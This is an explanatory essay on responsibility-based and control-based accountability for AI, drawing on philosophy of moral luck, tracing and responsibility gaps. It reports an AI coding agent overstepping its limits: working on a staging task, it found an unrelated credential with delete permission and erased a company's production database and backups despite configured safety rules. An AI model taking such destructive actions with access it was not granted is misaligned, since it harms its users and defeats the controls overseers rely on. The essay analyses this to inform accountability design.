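# Responsibility-based and control-based frameworks for accountability in AI development

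## What do responsibility-based and control-based frameworks ask for?

Accountability in AI development means that the people and firms that build or use AI systems must explain their conduct to others, who can judge it and impose consequences. Lawmakers and companies can arrange this in two broad ways. A responsibility-based framework sets out who must answer, pay or face punishment for an AI system's effects. Examples include negligence law and contracts that assign losses. A control-based framework requires limits on the system, or power over it, before harm happens. These measures include tests before release, narrow permissions, monitoring, human approval of risky steps and a way to shut the system down.

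The two frameworks compete to some extent. Tests and approval steps take time and money, and a firm that expects to pay for any damage may argue that it should decide for itself how many to use. Whether that argument works depends on what responsibility is expected to achieve.

### A deleted database

In April 2026 an AI agent (a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks on a computer) deleted the main database of PocketOS, an American company that makes booking software for car rental firms. Four companies were involved, according to *Gone in 9 seconds*, a news report from the Australian Computer Society. Anthropic trained the model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anysphere built Cursor, the coding tool that ran the model as an agent. Railway hosted the data. PocketOS had assigned the agent a routine task in a staging environment, a place for testing changes away from the live product.

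According to PocketOS's founder, Jeremy Crane, the agent hit a credential mismatch, found an unrelated connection to Railway that had permission to delete, and used it to erase a storage volume. The deletion took nine seconds, and the latest backups were on the same volume. Farrant (2026) reported in *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* that the outage lasted more than 30 hours and cut rental firms off from customer records and bookings. Crane confirmed two days after the deletion that the data was back.

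Someone using a responsibility-based framework would have wanted to settle, before the agent ran, who would owe a rental firm an explanation and who would owe it money if it lost its bookings. PocketOS's contracts with its customers and suppliers, an insurance policy, or the general law might provide the answer. After the deletion, the same person would look for whoever caused the loss, ask whether they had fallen short of a duty, and work out what the rental firms should recover. The parties disagreed about this at once. Crane criticised Cursor and, more heavily, Railway's design. Critics on social media replied that PocketOS had allowed the agent too much access, and Crane answered that the agent had found the access without anyone giving it.

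Applying a control-based framework means checking whether an agent working in the staging environment could reach live data, whether the host required confirmation before destroying a volume, and whether there was a copy the agent could not touch. PocketOS did have safety rules in the agent's configuration, and Crane said Cursor's own safeguards failed at the same time. But such rules are instructions to a model, which can act against them, and by Crane's account nothing on Railway's side delayed the command. After an incident, the framework requires finding and building the missing barrier. Railway did this by changing its interface, and its engineer Mahmoud Abdelwahab wrote that the same thing could not happen again. The change protects Railway's other customers but does not compensate the rental firms.

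### The actor and the forum

The usual definition of accountability comes from political science. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Bovens wanted to establish whether European Union bodies were accountable at all, and complained that the word had become a catch-all for good intentions. On his narrower definition, one party (the actor) owes another (the forum) an account of what it did and why. The forum can question the actor and judge its conduct, and the actor may suffer for it. The forum might be a court, a parliament, an audit office or a journalist, and the consequences might be a fine or a ruined reputation. For Bovens, the consequences need not follow, but they must be possible, because otherwise the actor is only volunteering information.

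By this test, a rental firm that sues PocketOS clearly has an accountability relation with it. Railway's public post about the incident is a weaker case. Customers could read it, complain and leave, but probably nobody could make Railway answer a particular question. The agent also produced a text listing the rules it had broken, which was widely reported as a "confession". Nobody could hold the agent to that text in any ordinary sense, and it did not establish what the four companies owed.

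The definition leaves open who is accountable, for what, to whom and in which circumstances. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) points out that the accountable actor need not be the one at fault. A legislature may choose a firm because it is wealthy, or an officer because of their rank or ability to explain what happened.

Bovens also separates accountability from control, which he takes to mean having power over people and organisations. Control can come before or after the fact, through orders, laws or financial incentives, and accountability is only one form of it. A control-based framework is ultimately about control over an AI system, and much confusion comes from treating these two kinds of control as the same. A regulator can have great power over a developer even if neither has much power over what a model does. A developer can also control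 its model closely without being accountable to anyone.

### Four kinds of responsibility

"Responsible" also has several senses, and people arguing about AI often switch between them. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes four, following the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart.

Causal responsibility means being a cause of an event, though not necessarily the main one. Porter and colleagues suggest a test from legal theory, under which a cause is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together were sufficient for the outcome. At PocketOS, the set might contain the agent's command, the connection with authority to delete, the absence of a confirmation step and the storage of backups on the same volume as the data. Without any one of these conditions, the others would not have wiped out both the data and its latest copies. All four are therefore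 causes, but identifying them as causes does not yet assign blame to anyone.

Role responsibility covers the tasks and duties that come with a position. On this account, an AI system can have tasks but no moral or legal duties. Porter and colleagues add that an assigned duty should be clear, suited to its context, achievable with the support available, and compatible with the holder's other duties. An engineer who must both ship on Friday and guarantee safety may have duties that conflict.

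Legal responsibility is liability to be punished or to pay compensation. In negligence, a claimant has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused a harm within the scope of that duty. Under other rules, a party can be liable without being at fault, as when an employer has to pay for a wrong that an employee committed.

Moral responsibility has the most demanding conditions. The actor must have helped cause the outcome, been able in practice to choose otherwise, and been able to foresee the consequences. To deserve blame, the actor must also have breached a moral duty or a standard of care. Crane says he did not know that Railway kept the backups on the same volume as the data, though this was in Railway's documentation. How much to blame him depends largely on whether he should have known.

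Liability and moral blame apply to something that has already happened, while role responsibility is a duty to do something from now on. A firm can take on the job of keeping a system safe without having done anything wrong, and it can owe damages for a past accident without having any power to prevent the next one. Control-based frameworks rely heavily on role responsibility, since somebody has to hold the job of testing, monitoring or approving.

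### Technical control and who holds it

Technical control is the ability to shape, limit, monitor and stop an AI system. No single firm has all of it. A developer trains a model and decides on its release, while a deployer uses the model in a product or organisation and sets its permissions. Other firms, such as Anysphere and Railway, are also part of the sequence from training to use, which is called the value chain.

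| Means of control | What it does | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Shapes what the model tends to do, including when it refuses or asks first | The developer, and any deployer that trains the model further |
| Testing | Looks for dangerous abilities and failures | The developer before release; the deployer in its own setting; outside auditors if they have access |
| Access limits | Keep the system away from data, keys and tools that its task does not need | The deployer, the maker of the agent software and the host |
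| Monitoring | Records what the system does and flags trouble | Whoever runs the model, and the deployer |
| Approval steps | Hold a risky action until a person agrees | The agent maker, the deployer and the host |
| Shutdown and recovery | Stop the system and restore what it damaged | The deployer for its own agent; the developer for a model on its own servers; the host for stored data |

If a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone can run a copy, so the developer can no longer do much of what the last three rows describe.

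People disagree about who in the AI value chain should carry the main burden of accountability. In public comments collected for the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration's (NTIA) *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024), the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wanted regulators to focus on deployers, because they make the decisions that matter most to society. SaferAI, which works on AI risk, instead listed measures for the laboratories, including tests for dangerous capabilities, third-party audits and red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. NTIA concluded that both developers and deployers should be accountable. Developers know things about a model that nobody else does, and deployers know where it will run. In the PocketOS case, for example, Anthropic could hardly have known that the agent had a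 way to reach the live data, and PocketOS could not retrain the model.

### From faulty software to AI law

The worry predates machine learning. *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2012) describes the classic case of the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s and contributed to three deaths. Software errors, inadequate testing, a bad interface and a poor response to accident reports all played a part. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who analysed the accidents, found it hard to blame any single person.

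In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability in a computerized society. First, many people work on a system, so the person nearest an accident is often not the one who made the decision behind it. Second, programmers treat bugs as a natural hazard. Third, people blame the computer, which she compared to blaming the bullet in a shooting. Fourth, software companies keep ownership of their products but disclaim liability for them, usually in the terms of service.

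Cooper and colleagues revisited the four barriers a quarter of a century later and found that they had grown. A company may now build on a model that another company trained, and that model is itself the work of many people. Bugs have become harder to call mistakes, because a statistical system will make some errors even when everyone has done their job well. If a developer promises that a skin cancer detector will be right 94% of the time, it can treat each wrong diagnosis as part of the expected 6%. Cooper and colleagues do think that tracing a harm back through the chain is a solvable technical problem.

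Military systems made control central to the debate. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking military aircraft and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. Two nearby warships had identified the plane correctly. Their captains could have objected but did not, because they assumed that the Vincennes, with its automated Aegis system, had better information. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" for cases where nobody controls a learning machine well enough to be fairly blamed for what it does. When governments began to discuss autonomous weapons at the United Nations in the 2010s, campaigners asked for "meaningful human control" over each use of force, which people must exercise before a weapon fires.

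The AI laws of the 2020s draw on both traditions. The European Union's AI Act, parts of which took effect in August 2024, requires producers of high-risk systems to assess them against set requirements before deployment. This duty is a control in content, but it takes the form of a responsibility because it names a firm and exposes it to penalties. Negligence law starts from responsibility, but a court deciding whether a developer took reasonable care mostly looks at which controls it had. *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance* (Lechterman, 2021) lists courts, auditors, the press and market forces as accountability mechanisms, alongside algorithmic impact assessments and keeping a human in the loop. Most real schemes are similar mixtures, so lawmakers have to judge how many of the required controls a strong rule about responsibility would make unnecessary.

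### Three meanings of "substitute"

The claim that responsibility can substitute for control can mean any of three things, and a person can accept one and reject the others.

One is the ethical claim that people can be responsible for what they did not control. Nissenbaum thought that a person may have to answer for harm done by a subordinate, a pet or a technological artefact without being to blame for it. Lechterman contrasts this with a philosophical view on which people are accountable only for what they are responsible for. Porter and colleagues make control a condition of moral responsibility, so on their view people cannot be blamed for what they did not control, though some kinds of legal liability may still apply. Even if the claim is true, it is only about whom we may fairly hold to account, and holding them to account does not undo a harm such as the loss of a database.

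Another is a prediction that firms will build the controls themselves, without a regulator's order, if they expect to pay for harm. Bovens saw the same mechanism in government, where officials who anticipate a forum's bad opinion adjust their policies in advance. Responsibility here replaces the rule requiring technical controls, but the controls are still built. The prediction can fail if a firm does not expect a claim, does not know which control would have helped, or has too little money for the threat to matter. Railway did improve its interface, but only after the loss, and public criticism of its design seems as likely a reason as fear of a lawsuit.

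The last claim is that prevention matters less if whoever is responsible compensates the victim in full, because the victim ends up no worse off. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* contains the standard objection, that focusing on who must compensate overlooks other valuable parts of responsibility, such as answerability. Money also replaces some losses better than others. A rental firm can put a price on a weekend of missed bookings. It is harder to price what the professor lost in Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*, which included a year of lecture notes, and no payment could have compensated the Therac-25 patients who died.

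## Can anyone be responsible for an outcome they did not control?

Almost everyone excuses people for harm they could not help causing, and for harm they did not foresee and could not have been expected to foresee. *The Truth about Tracing* (Fischer and Tognazzini, 2009) illustrates both excuses. A man whose kleptomania gives him a literally irresistible urge to steal cannot help stealing. A guest who ruins a surprise party by talking about it did not know it was a surprise, because nobody had told him.

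Philosophers turn these excuses into two conditions on moral responsibility. Under the control condition, people are morally responsible only for what was sufficiently under their control. Under the knowledge condition, they are responsible only if they also knew, or should have known, what their conduct might lead to.

Ordinary reactions support the ideas that people are not to blame for what they cannot control and that we should not judge two people differently because of factors outside their control. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) gives the example of a woman who steps on your toes. If you learn that somebody pushed her, you stop blaming her. Similarly, if two drivers obey every rule of the road and a dog runs in front of one car and dies, most people would not think worse of that driver than of the other. Blame is also unpleasant, and it seems unfair to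 impose it on somebody who could not have avoided it.

### Control when there is no alternative

Intuitively, controlling an action means being able to do something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) states the corresponding principle that people are morally responsible for what they have done only if they could have done otherwise.

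In *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, Frankfurt (1969) attacked the principle with a story. Black wants Jones to perform a certain action but would prefer not to reveal his involvement. He waits until Jones is about to decide, and he will step in only if Jones is clearly going to decide the other way. Jones then decides, for his own reasons, to do what Black wanted, and Black does nothing. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet he seems just as responsible as if Black had not been there. Frankfurt argues that the conditions that make an action unavoidable may play no part in bringing it about.

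*Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* sets out one objection to this, which is that Black needs some early sign of what Jones will decide. Whether Jones shows that sign is up to him, so he still has a limited alternative. *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities* says more bluntly that anyone persuaded by the story has fallen for a bad argument.

Those who side with Frankfurt need an account of control that doesn't require having alternatives. The best-known is guidance control, which John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza developed in a 1998 book. An agent has guidance control over an action if the action comes from the agent's own decision-making mechanism and that mechanism responds to reasons. In Fischer and Tognazzini's summary, the agent must have taken responsibility for the mechanism, and the mechanism needs some mix of receptivity (recognising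 reasons) and reactivity (acting on them). Jones has guidance control because he reached the decision through his own deliberation and would have recognised a good reason against it. The kleptomaniac lacks it, since he would steal even with a police officer watching. The mechanism need not involve deliberation, so a habit can qualify.

A developer might argue that a rival was about to release an equally dangerous model, so the harm would have happened anyway. If Frankfurt is right, that does not by itself excuse the firm whose own decision produced the harm. But guidance control alone cannot make a developer responsible for something destructive that a model does months after release, because that act does not come from any mechanism of the developer's. If the developer is morally responsible for it, the responsibility has to come from an earlier decision.

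### The drunk driver and the released model

Philosophers use the case of a drunk driver to explain how someone can be responsible for an outcome he did not control. Dan drinks heavily at a party, drives home with slowed reflexes and runs over a pedestrian. He lacks the control that responsibility requires at the moment of the collision, but people still hold him responsible because he had control when he started drinking. His responsibility is derivative because it traces back to a choice he did control. Tracing also requires foresight at the time of that choice. Shabo (2014), in *More Trouble with Tracing*, contrasts the drunk driver with a motorist whose new medicine has an unknown side effect, and who may be just as dangerous on the road but is not to blame for driving.

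Vargas (2005), in *The Trouble with Tracing*, argued that the foresight that tracing requires is often missing. His best-known example is Jeff, a middle manager who lays off long-serving employees rudely and callously. Jeff became insensitive because at 15 he decided that girls preferred jerks and trained himself to behave like one. Suppose that by middle age he cannot do better. Most people still blame him, but no 15-year-old could have foreseen that a plan to attract girls would lead him to mistreat employees during layoffs. Vargas concluded that philosophers must give up tracing, revise the knowledge condition, or accept that people are responsible less often than we suppose.

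Fischer and Tognazzini doubted that Jeff had lost control, since we normally assume that jerks could behave better. Their main reply, though, is that the outcome can be described more broadly. The young Jeff could not have foreseen that he would fire those employees on that day, just as drinkers do not know in advance exactly what they will do. But he could have foreseen that becoming a jerk would lead him to treat some people badly, and they think this is enough to make him responsible.

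Shabo thinks the reply works for Jeff only because Jeff decided to become a certain kind of person. Other people drift into their faults over years without the risk ever being obvious. He tentatively suggests that they may be to blame for the cumulative effect of many free choices, even though they could not have foreseen it at any particular time.

Now suppose a developer releases a model knowing from tests that it occasionally ignores instructions or takes destructive shortcuts, but not when or where it will do so. Later an agent running on the model erases a company's records, as happened at PocketOS. The developer could have foreseen that some agent would eventually destroy something its user wanted to keep, though not that this agent would find that connection and delete that volume. On Fischer and Tognazzini's approach, being able to foresee the harm in those general terms may well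 satisfy the knowledge condition. Negligence law draws a similar line. According to Ewing's *The Structure of Tort Law, Revisited* (2015), defendants are generally liable only for kinds of harm that were reasonably foreseeable, but they must then pay for the full extent of the harm, even if an unusual weakness in the victim made it much worse.

If foreseeing that something will go wrong were enough to meet the knowledge condition, the condition would excuse almost nobody, because anyone who makes anything can foresee that. A sensible test is whether the developer knew enough to do something about the risk. A developer who knows that a model may delete data it can reach has a reason to warn customers and build in a confirmation step. Knowing only that the model may misbehave gives much less guidance, although it is a reason to test further before release.

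A developer can foresee that a model will sometimes cause harm without being at fault when it does. Blame depends mostly on whether the risk was worth taking and whether the developer took proper precautions. Driving drunk is wrong even if nobody gets hurt, but releasing a useful model with a low, known failure rate may be reasonable, just as selling cars is reasonable even though some will crash.

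Dan makes his choice in a single evening, whereas a model is the product of thousands of decisions about data and training, and perhaps none of them alone made the later failure foreseeable. In this respect, the developer seems more like Shabo's drifters. However, a developer that runs the model on its own servers keeps making choices after release. Each incident report makes a more specific harm foreseeable, and keeping the model on sale is a new decision. A developer that has published the weights has far fewer later choices to which responsibility could be traced. Matthias, writing about responsibility gaps, doubted that the makers of learning machines have enough control at any stage.

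### Two laboratories, one accident

Suppose two laboratories train similar models, run the same tests and set the same access limits. One model then deletes a customer's records in an unusual combination of circumstances that never arises for the other. If people are responsible only for what they control, the two laboratories deserve the same judgement, though they are very unlikely to receive it.

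Bernard Williams named this problem "moral luck" in 1976, and he expected the phrase to sound like a contradiction. Moral luck occurs when we correctly judge people for something that depends significantly on factors beyond their control. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Thomas Nagel's four kinds: luck in how things turn out, in the circumstances people face, in the character they have, and in the earlier causes of what they do. The laboratories differ in how things turned out, and perhaps also in which customers happened to sign up.

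Nagel saw that a strict control condition would excuse far more than accidents. Nobody chooses their upbringing or temperament, and these shape every intention a person forms. If we subtract everything that depends on luck, he wrote, the area of genuine agency shrinks to "an extensionless point". So if a developer could not be responsible for an accident because it did not control every cause, nobody could be responsible for anything. Responsibility must therefore require only sufficient control over an outcome.

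If both laboratories took every reasonable precaution, they are like the two careful drivers, and neither deserves blame. The case is harder if both skipped the same important test. Wolf (2001), in *The Moral of Moral Luck*, discusses two truck drivers who neglect their brakes and so raise their risk of an accident by ten per cent. One of them hits and kills a child who runs out in front of his truck. Wolf agrees that the drivers are equally blameworthy. But she would be appalled if the unlucky driver slept soundly and carried on as before, which is roughly what we would expect of the lucky one. She thinks the unlucky driver should feel so bad that his friends have to remind him how much of what happened was luck.

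According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michael Zimmerman distinguishes how much a person is responsible for from how blameworthy the person is. On his view, the unlucky laboratory is responsible for more things than the lucky one but is not more to blame. Hartman's *In Defense of Moral Luck* argues instead that luck in results can partly determine how blameworthy someone is. The legal philosopher Michael Moore thinks Wolf's position is unstable, because once we grant that the unlucky driver should blame himself more, we have no good reason left to deny that he is more blameworthy.

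Some of the disagreement may come from whether people compare these cases or judge them one at a time. In experiments by Markus Kneer and Edouard Machery, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, participants who saw a harmful and a harmless version side by side tended to blame both agents equally. Participants who saw only one version blamed the agent more when there was harm, almost entirely because they thought the agent had been more negligent.

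The public normally sees only the laboratory that had the accident, so it will tend to infer carelessness from the result. This inference has some basis, because outsiders seldom know what precautions a laboratory took and an accident is some evidence that they were poor. But an accident is a better reason to investigate a laboratory than to blame it. A laboratory that skipped the same test and was lucky attracts no attention. A rule requiring the test before release would catch both laboratories, while a negligence claim would reach only the one with a victim.

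It is much easier to say that the duty to repair should differ, because only one laboratory has anything to repair. Even so, it is debatable whether that laboratory should pay the full cost. Ewing discusses a proposal for an "at-fault pool", to which everyone who takes unreasonable risks contributes in proportion to their fault, and from which victims draw compensation. Both laboratories would then pay the same. This seems fairer between them, although somebody would have to find the laboratory that caused no harm and measure its fault. A pool cannot replace explanation and apology, however, because the customer wants to hear these from the laboratory whose model destroyed the records.

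### Keeping the gains and owning the losses

The legal philosopher Tony Honoré thought that people are responsible for the results of what they do whether or not they are at fault, an idea called outcome responsibility. In *Being Responsible and Being a Victim of Circumstance* (Honoré, 1998), he starts from the fact that nobody acts with complete certainty about the consequences, so acting always involves taking a chance. In an earlier article, which Ewing quotes, he wrote that "choosing is inescapably betting". People take the credit for good results even when they owe much of their success to luck. A manager, for example, gets credit for a good year in which the market moved in the firm's favour. People therefore cannot disown the results when luck goes against them, and those who control a situation from which they may gain must also take the risk of the corresponding loss.

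Honoré applies this to businesses and states as well as individuals. The consequences can be mild. Someone who trips a stranger purely by accident owes an apology and a hand up, and perhaps nothing more.

The argument fits AI developers rather well. A developer often cannot predict what a new model will be good at, but it still gets the revenue and reputation when the model turns out to have a valuable ability that nobody planned. It would be odd if no one were responsible for the unplanned failures. Honoré's principle still requires the developer to control the venture, including the decision to release, even if it does not control what the model does on a given day.

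According to Ewing, Stephen Perry objected that Honoré had conflated two ideas: that our results are part of who we are, and that holding people to their results is a fair lottery, from which every reasonably capable person gains more than they lose over time. Perry replied that the second claim is false unless "capable" just means "likely to gain". Honoré's partial answer is that even the losers benefit from a system that holds others responsible for harming them. That may be little comfort to a clumsy person who keeps having to pay. A company deserves less sympathy because it can calculate its odds and stay out of the market.

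Perry himself holds that people are responsible for a harmful outcome only if they had the capacity and opportunity to foresee and avoid it. This would restore something close to the knowledge condition, and it would excuse a developer whose model failed in a way that no available test could have revealed.

The usual justification for making blameless people pay is that they acted under a social practice, such as strict liability. A further objection is that the practice may not have existed when they acted, which makes it hard to say that they accepted the risk of having to pay. Zellentin (2018), in *Outcome Responsibility*, considers people in this position, whose past emissions contributed to climate change through no fault of their own. The objection has less force against a company that releases a model in 2026, because its lawyers can advise it on product liability.

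Honoré's principle also does not specify who has gained. Deployers and users profit from a model too, so they may owe part of the loss. Keating (2006) argues in *Strict Liability and the Mitigation of Moral Luck* that strict liability can soften the effect of luck. A large firm that pays for all the accidents its activity causes can treat them as a regular cost of business, whereas one mistake can ruin an individual. The economic case for strict liability does not depend on these arguments.

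### A duty to take responsibility

People sometimes accept responsibility that nobody else could have assigned to them. Wolf thinks this willingness is a virtue, though one without a name. Somebody who breaks a vase should offer to pay for it even if it is unclear whether they were at fault. We would find the same offer from a bystander generous and slightly puzzling, but we expect it of the person who broke the vase. Wolf calls the willingness a virtue because it is close to generosity and because it shows a healthy acceptance that our effects on the world, including accidental ones, are part of our lives. She adds that people can take too much responsibility as well as too little.

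In *Being Responsible, Taking Responsibility, and Penumbral Agency*, Enoch (2011) distinguishes between being responsible and taking responsibility. Enoch argues that people may be able to make themselves responsible, by an act of will, for things such as their child's behaviour or the unforeseen consequences of their own acts, and that they sometimes have a moral duty to do so. A developer that refused to take responsibility after an accident might then be acting wrongly, even if the accident was nobody's fault.

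Philosophers disagree about whether this makes sense for AI. Boll (2024), in *The Pluralist View of Taking Responsibility*, lists the results of AI among the things for which philosophers ask whether taking responsibility is intelligible. Wolf's point about a healthy sense of self applies to human beings, and a corporation may not have a sense of self to protect. Ewing, however, uses Christian List and Philip Pettit's theory of group agents to argue that a corporation can own its acts in a morally meaningful way. Honoré's argument applies more easily to companies, because they keep their gains.

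According to *Responsibility beyond Control*, a person can also take on forward-looking responsibility for things that are still beyond their control. An engineer who agrees to look after the safety of a poorly understood model does something like this. Doing so can be admirable, and it can spur the engineer to learn how to control the model. But it also suits a firm that wants someone to blame. Porter and colleagues' requirement that an assigned duty be achievable with the support available is a useful safeguard against this.

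### Which kinds of responsibility need control?

The case for requiring control is strongest for punishment. H. L. A. Hart asked why a criminal should get a lighter punishment just because the intended harm happened not to occur. American law generally punishes attempted murder less than murder, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the Model Penal Code, an influential draft statute, prescribes equal punishment for attempts and completed crimes in at least some cases. Those who defend lighter punishment for attempts need a reason for letting luck affect the sentence. Few would defend punishing someone who had no relevant control at any stage.

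Most philosophers also tie blame to control, either at the time of the act or at some earlier choice. T. M. Scanlon is an important exception. As Ewing explains, Scanlon thinks we can blame people for their faulty attitudes even if they had no control over how they came to have them. Scanlon's view would still not justify blaming a developer for an accident that reflected no carelessness or indifference on its part.

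The duty to explain an outcome requires less control over it than other forms of responsibility do. If a laboratory's model deletes a customer's records, the laboratory can owe the customer an explanation even if it turns out to be blameless, because others need that explanation to find out whether the laboratory was at fault.

The disagreement is sharpest over repair and payment. Honoré holds that a person who trips a stranger owes some repair even without being at fault, and Wolf would at least expect the person to offer it. Scanlon's view points the other way, because he thinks that fairness matters most when we impose burdens, and that people have less of a complaint about burdens they had a good opportunity to avoid. Ewing gives the example of a man of very low intelligence who negligently burns down his neighbour's house. The fire is his doing, but it may be unfair to make him pay for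 all the damage.

The two views differ less when applied to companies. A developer that could not have stopped a particular deletion could still have delayed the release, restricted access to the model, or bought insurance. That is probably enough control to make it fair for the developer to pay. It would not be fair to make an employee pay if their job was to watch the system and they had no means of stopping it.

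## Do learning machines cause harm for which nobody can be blamed?

A developer may be to blame for harm it could no longer stop if it made a careless choice earlier. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, argued in 2004 that this reasoning fails for machines that learn. His argument has four steps:

1. We can fairly hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it and can predict its behaviour.
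2. A learning machine develops new behaviour while it operates, which its manufacturer and operator cannot predict even in principle.
3. Neither of them therefore has enough control, and it would be unjust to hold either responsible for what the machine does.
4. Society must either stop using such machines or accept a gap that the traditional ideas of responsibility cannot bridge.

Matthias thought the first option in step 4 was unrealistic because engineers were already using neural networks to schedule lifts and identify lung cancer cells. He wanted some way of dealing with the gap, both in moral practice and in law.

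The second step depends on a contrast with older software. A programmer who writes every instruction can, at least in principle, work out what the program will do. Someone who trains a neural network sets up a process that produces the behaviour, and so gives up some control over it. This is true even of a language model that stops learning at release, because its developer still cannot list everything it will do.

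The first two steps of the argument are open to obvious objections. The first doesn't specify when a person needs control, and having it when deciding to release the machine might be enough. The second doesn't specify what the person must be able to predict. Foreseeing the general kind of harm may be enough, as Fischer and Tognazzini thought in Jeff's case.

### The robot war criminal

*Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) applies the same worry to autonomous weapons. At the time, the US Army was planning to have a robot army ready by 2012. Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have surrendered. A human pilot who did this would be tried for a war crime, so Sparrow asks who could be tried when the aircraft does it.

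Sparrow rules out the programmers because they built the weapon to make its own choices, which includes making unexpected ones. He rules out the commander because an order to use the weapon does not determine whom it attacks. He also rules out the machine because it cannot suffer, so nobody can punish it. Whether a future AI system could answer for its own acts is a separate question. *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* (Danaher, 2017) quotes Sparrow's admission that we could insist on blaming the officer anyway. Officers would then sometimes be held entirely responsible for "actions over which they had no control".

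Sparrow drew a stricter conclusion than Matthias. He argued that armies should not use autonomous weapons at all, because a war can be just only if somebody can be responsible for the deaths in it.

Two replies draw on how armies work. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that the chain of command already distributes responsibility, so nobody needs to find one person who is fully responsible. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose a "blank check", in which a person of high enough standing agrees in advance to be responsible for whatever the robots do. This would guarantee that somebody has to explain the bombing and perhaps resign over it, but it would not make a careful general guilty of a war crime. Schulzke's reply seems better on this point, because an officer who deploys a weapon without adequate testing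 has done something wrong, whatever it then attacks.

### Four gaps

In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) think that people who speak of "the" responsibility gap are treating four problems as one.

Matthias's problem is the *culpability gap*, in which nobody is properly to blame for a wrong. An automated car might involve a driver, a carmaker, two software suppliers, other motorists whose data trained the system, and the agencies that regulate traffic and license drivers. Together they might cause an avoidable crash that none of them could have predicted or prevented alone. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worry that people who can count on an excuse will take less care, and that victims may go without compensation. The public may also look for a scapegoat.

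The *moral accountability gap* is a loss of people's ability to explain their conduct to one another. A doctor who relies on an AI system for a diagnosis may be unable to explain the diagnosis to the patient. The system's designers may not know much more than the doctor about how it separates positive from negative cases. This can matter to the patient even if nobody has done anything wrong.

Citizens face a *public accountability gap* when they cannot get an explanation from those who exercise public power. Some American states used private contractors' digital systems to allocate welfare benefits, and when the systems made mistakes, the contractors could not or would not explain them. Programmers and data analysts now have much of the discretion that used to belong to case workers, whom claimants could meet. Trade secrecy can produce this gap even when the software is simple.

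Finally, the *active responsibility gap* concerns duties that people have before anything goes wrong. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe a technology manager who sincerely believes that her products benefit the public and that it is not her job to limit their harmful effects. Other people know their duty but cannot carry it out. Soldiers, for example, may have a new AI weapon, too little training, and superiors who press them to use it.

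Machine learning makes some of these gaps worse, but all of them can arise without it. Large bureaucracies caused harm with no clear culprit long before neural networks existed.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci favour meaningful human control as the remedy, and they apply it to the whole arrangement of people, machines and institutions. It has two conditions. *Tracking* requires the arrangement to respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts around it. *Tracing* requires that, for each relevant action, at least one person involved in designing, developing or using the system understands what it can and cannot do. That person must also know that others may rightly hold them responsible, and be capable of fulfilling the role. In the medical example, the hospital would have to train the doctor well enough to explain how she used the system and why she trusted it.

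They are wary of narrower remedies. Software that explains its outputs may let a few experts understand a crash months later without having helped anybody prevent it. A no-fault compensation scheme pays victims but does not settle who was responsible or how to avoid the next accident, and some companies can easily afford to pay. Their own remedy is to make sure, before any harm occurs, that somebody has the knowledge and power that blame requires, so fair blame depends on first establishing a good deal of control.

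### Choosing to release the machine

Many philosophers deny that there is a culpability gap, and their most common argument traces blame to the decision to use the machine. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, makes this argument using the case of a driver who knows he has epilepsy, has a seizure at the wheel and seriously injures a cyclist. Like a drunk driver, he had lost control when he hit the cyclist but had chosen to take a known risk. Most people would hold him responsible, even if they disagreed about whether to punish him.

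According to the chapter, three things are enough for moral responsibility: a causal link to the outcome, the ability to deliberate and decide, and the relevant knowledge. Continuing control is not required. A commander who deploys an autonomous weapon does not know when or where it will make a mistake, but knows or should know that it may kill civilians. Somebody who rides in a self-driving car similarly knows or should know that it may hit a cyclist. Both are responsible in the same way that an officer who gives a child a gun is responsible for the civilians the child shoots.

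Others reach similar conclusions for different reasons. Johannes Himmelreich argues that commanders have control over whether an autonomous weapon does harm because they command it. Sebastian Köhler, Neil Roughley and Hanno Sauer think our everyday ideas about responsibility are robust enough to cover the new machines. Daniel Tigard denies that technology creates a responsibility gap, because he sees responsibility as a flexible practice that can accommodate new kinds of technology.

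The argument from choice defeats Matthias's claim in its general form, but there are three difficulties.

First, the epileptic driver seems blameworthy partly because we imagine him taking a needless risk. If his doctor had told him that treatment had made another seizure very unlikely, we would probably blame him much less. The same goes for a developer that had good reason to think the risk of release was low.

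The chapter calls the user "the most obvious culprit", which fits a military commander better than someone who buys a car. An ordinary buyer cannot test the car's software and depends on what the manufacturer discloses. A duty to know about a product's dangers is fair only if the buyer has a realistic way of finding out.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci accept that a trained commander may be culpable for deploying a weapon he knows to be unpredictable, as may a car company's manager for putting an unpredictable vehicle on the road. They are more doubtful about technology developers, who have less power over management decisions. This limited power is a good reason to be cautious about blaming an individual engineer, but it does much less to excuse a company that both trains a model and decides when to release it.

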